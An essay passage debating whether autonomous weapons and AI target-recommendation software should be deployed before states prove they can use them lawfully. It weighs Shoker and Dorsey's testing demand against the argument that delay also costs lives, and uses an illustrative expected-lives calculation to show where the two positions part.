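Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, think a weapon should not be deployed while the evidence is incomplete. They argue that a state should have to prove before deployment that it can use a system lawfully, and that companies should give the state the information it needs to do so. In their view, the public should not have to find evidence of harm afterwards or trust a company's assurances.

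Shoker and Dorsey write mainly about software that recommends targets to people, and they think promises about fully autonomous weapons distract from this software. They want tests of the whole arrangement, including the data, the operators and the pace of work. As an example of weak evidence, they cite a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and it measures speed, not accuracy. Their argument applies at least as strongly to a weapon that attacks without human approval.

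The argument against waiting is that people also die during the delay. Soldiers and aircrews keep doing dangerous work that machines could take over, and less discriminating weapons stay in use. *Defining Autonomy* argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." An article in War on the Rocks adds that American forces in the Pacific may have to fight without reliable communications, which makes weapons that can operate on their own more important. *Defining Autonomy* also argues that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. But it also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has only come closest, so the size of Russia's lead is unclear.

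A rough calculation shows where the two positions part. Suppose a war will last 12 months and there is an 80% chance that a new weapon is good, in which case it saves ten lives a month. There is a 20% chance that it is bad and costs 60 lives a month until the army withdraws it. A three-month test would always tell which it is. Testing first saves an expected 0.8 × 9 × 10 = 72 lives. If the army fields the weapon at once and takes *T* months to notice that a bad one is bad, the expected saving is

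(0.8 × 12 × 10) − (0.2 × 60 × *T*) = 96 − 12*T*

With these invented figures, immediate use is better only if the army would notice a bad weapon within two months. Deception makes that less likely, because the people who assess the damage may be fooled by the same decoys as the weapon. After the 1991 war, analysts needed months to work out how many decoys Iraq had used. Anyone who wants to field a weapon early therefore especially needs inspectors who can identify what it hit. A real test would also miss some bad weapons, which weakens the case for waiting.

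Outside combat, the two sides agree more than their language suggests. *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the military begin experimenting now in its own exercises, and evaluate how autonomous systems fail before giving them more freedom. This is compatible with Shoker and Dorsey's demand for proof before deployment, and exercises against an opposing force could provide some of that proof.

If some weapon could pass, a written condition also answers the objection that caution could last indefinitely, because the wait ends when the weapon passes. To check whether passing is possible, testers can put trained crews and an existing weapon through the same trials before fixing the limits. If none of them comes close, the condition amounts to a ban, and its supporters should defend it as a ban.
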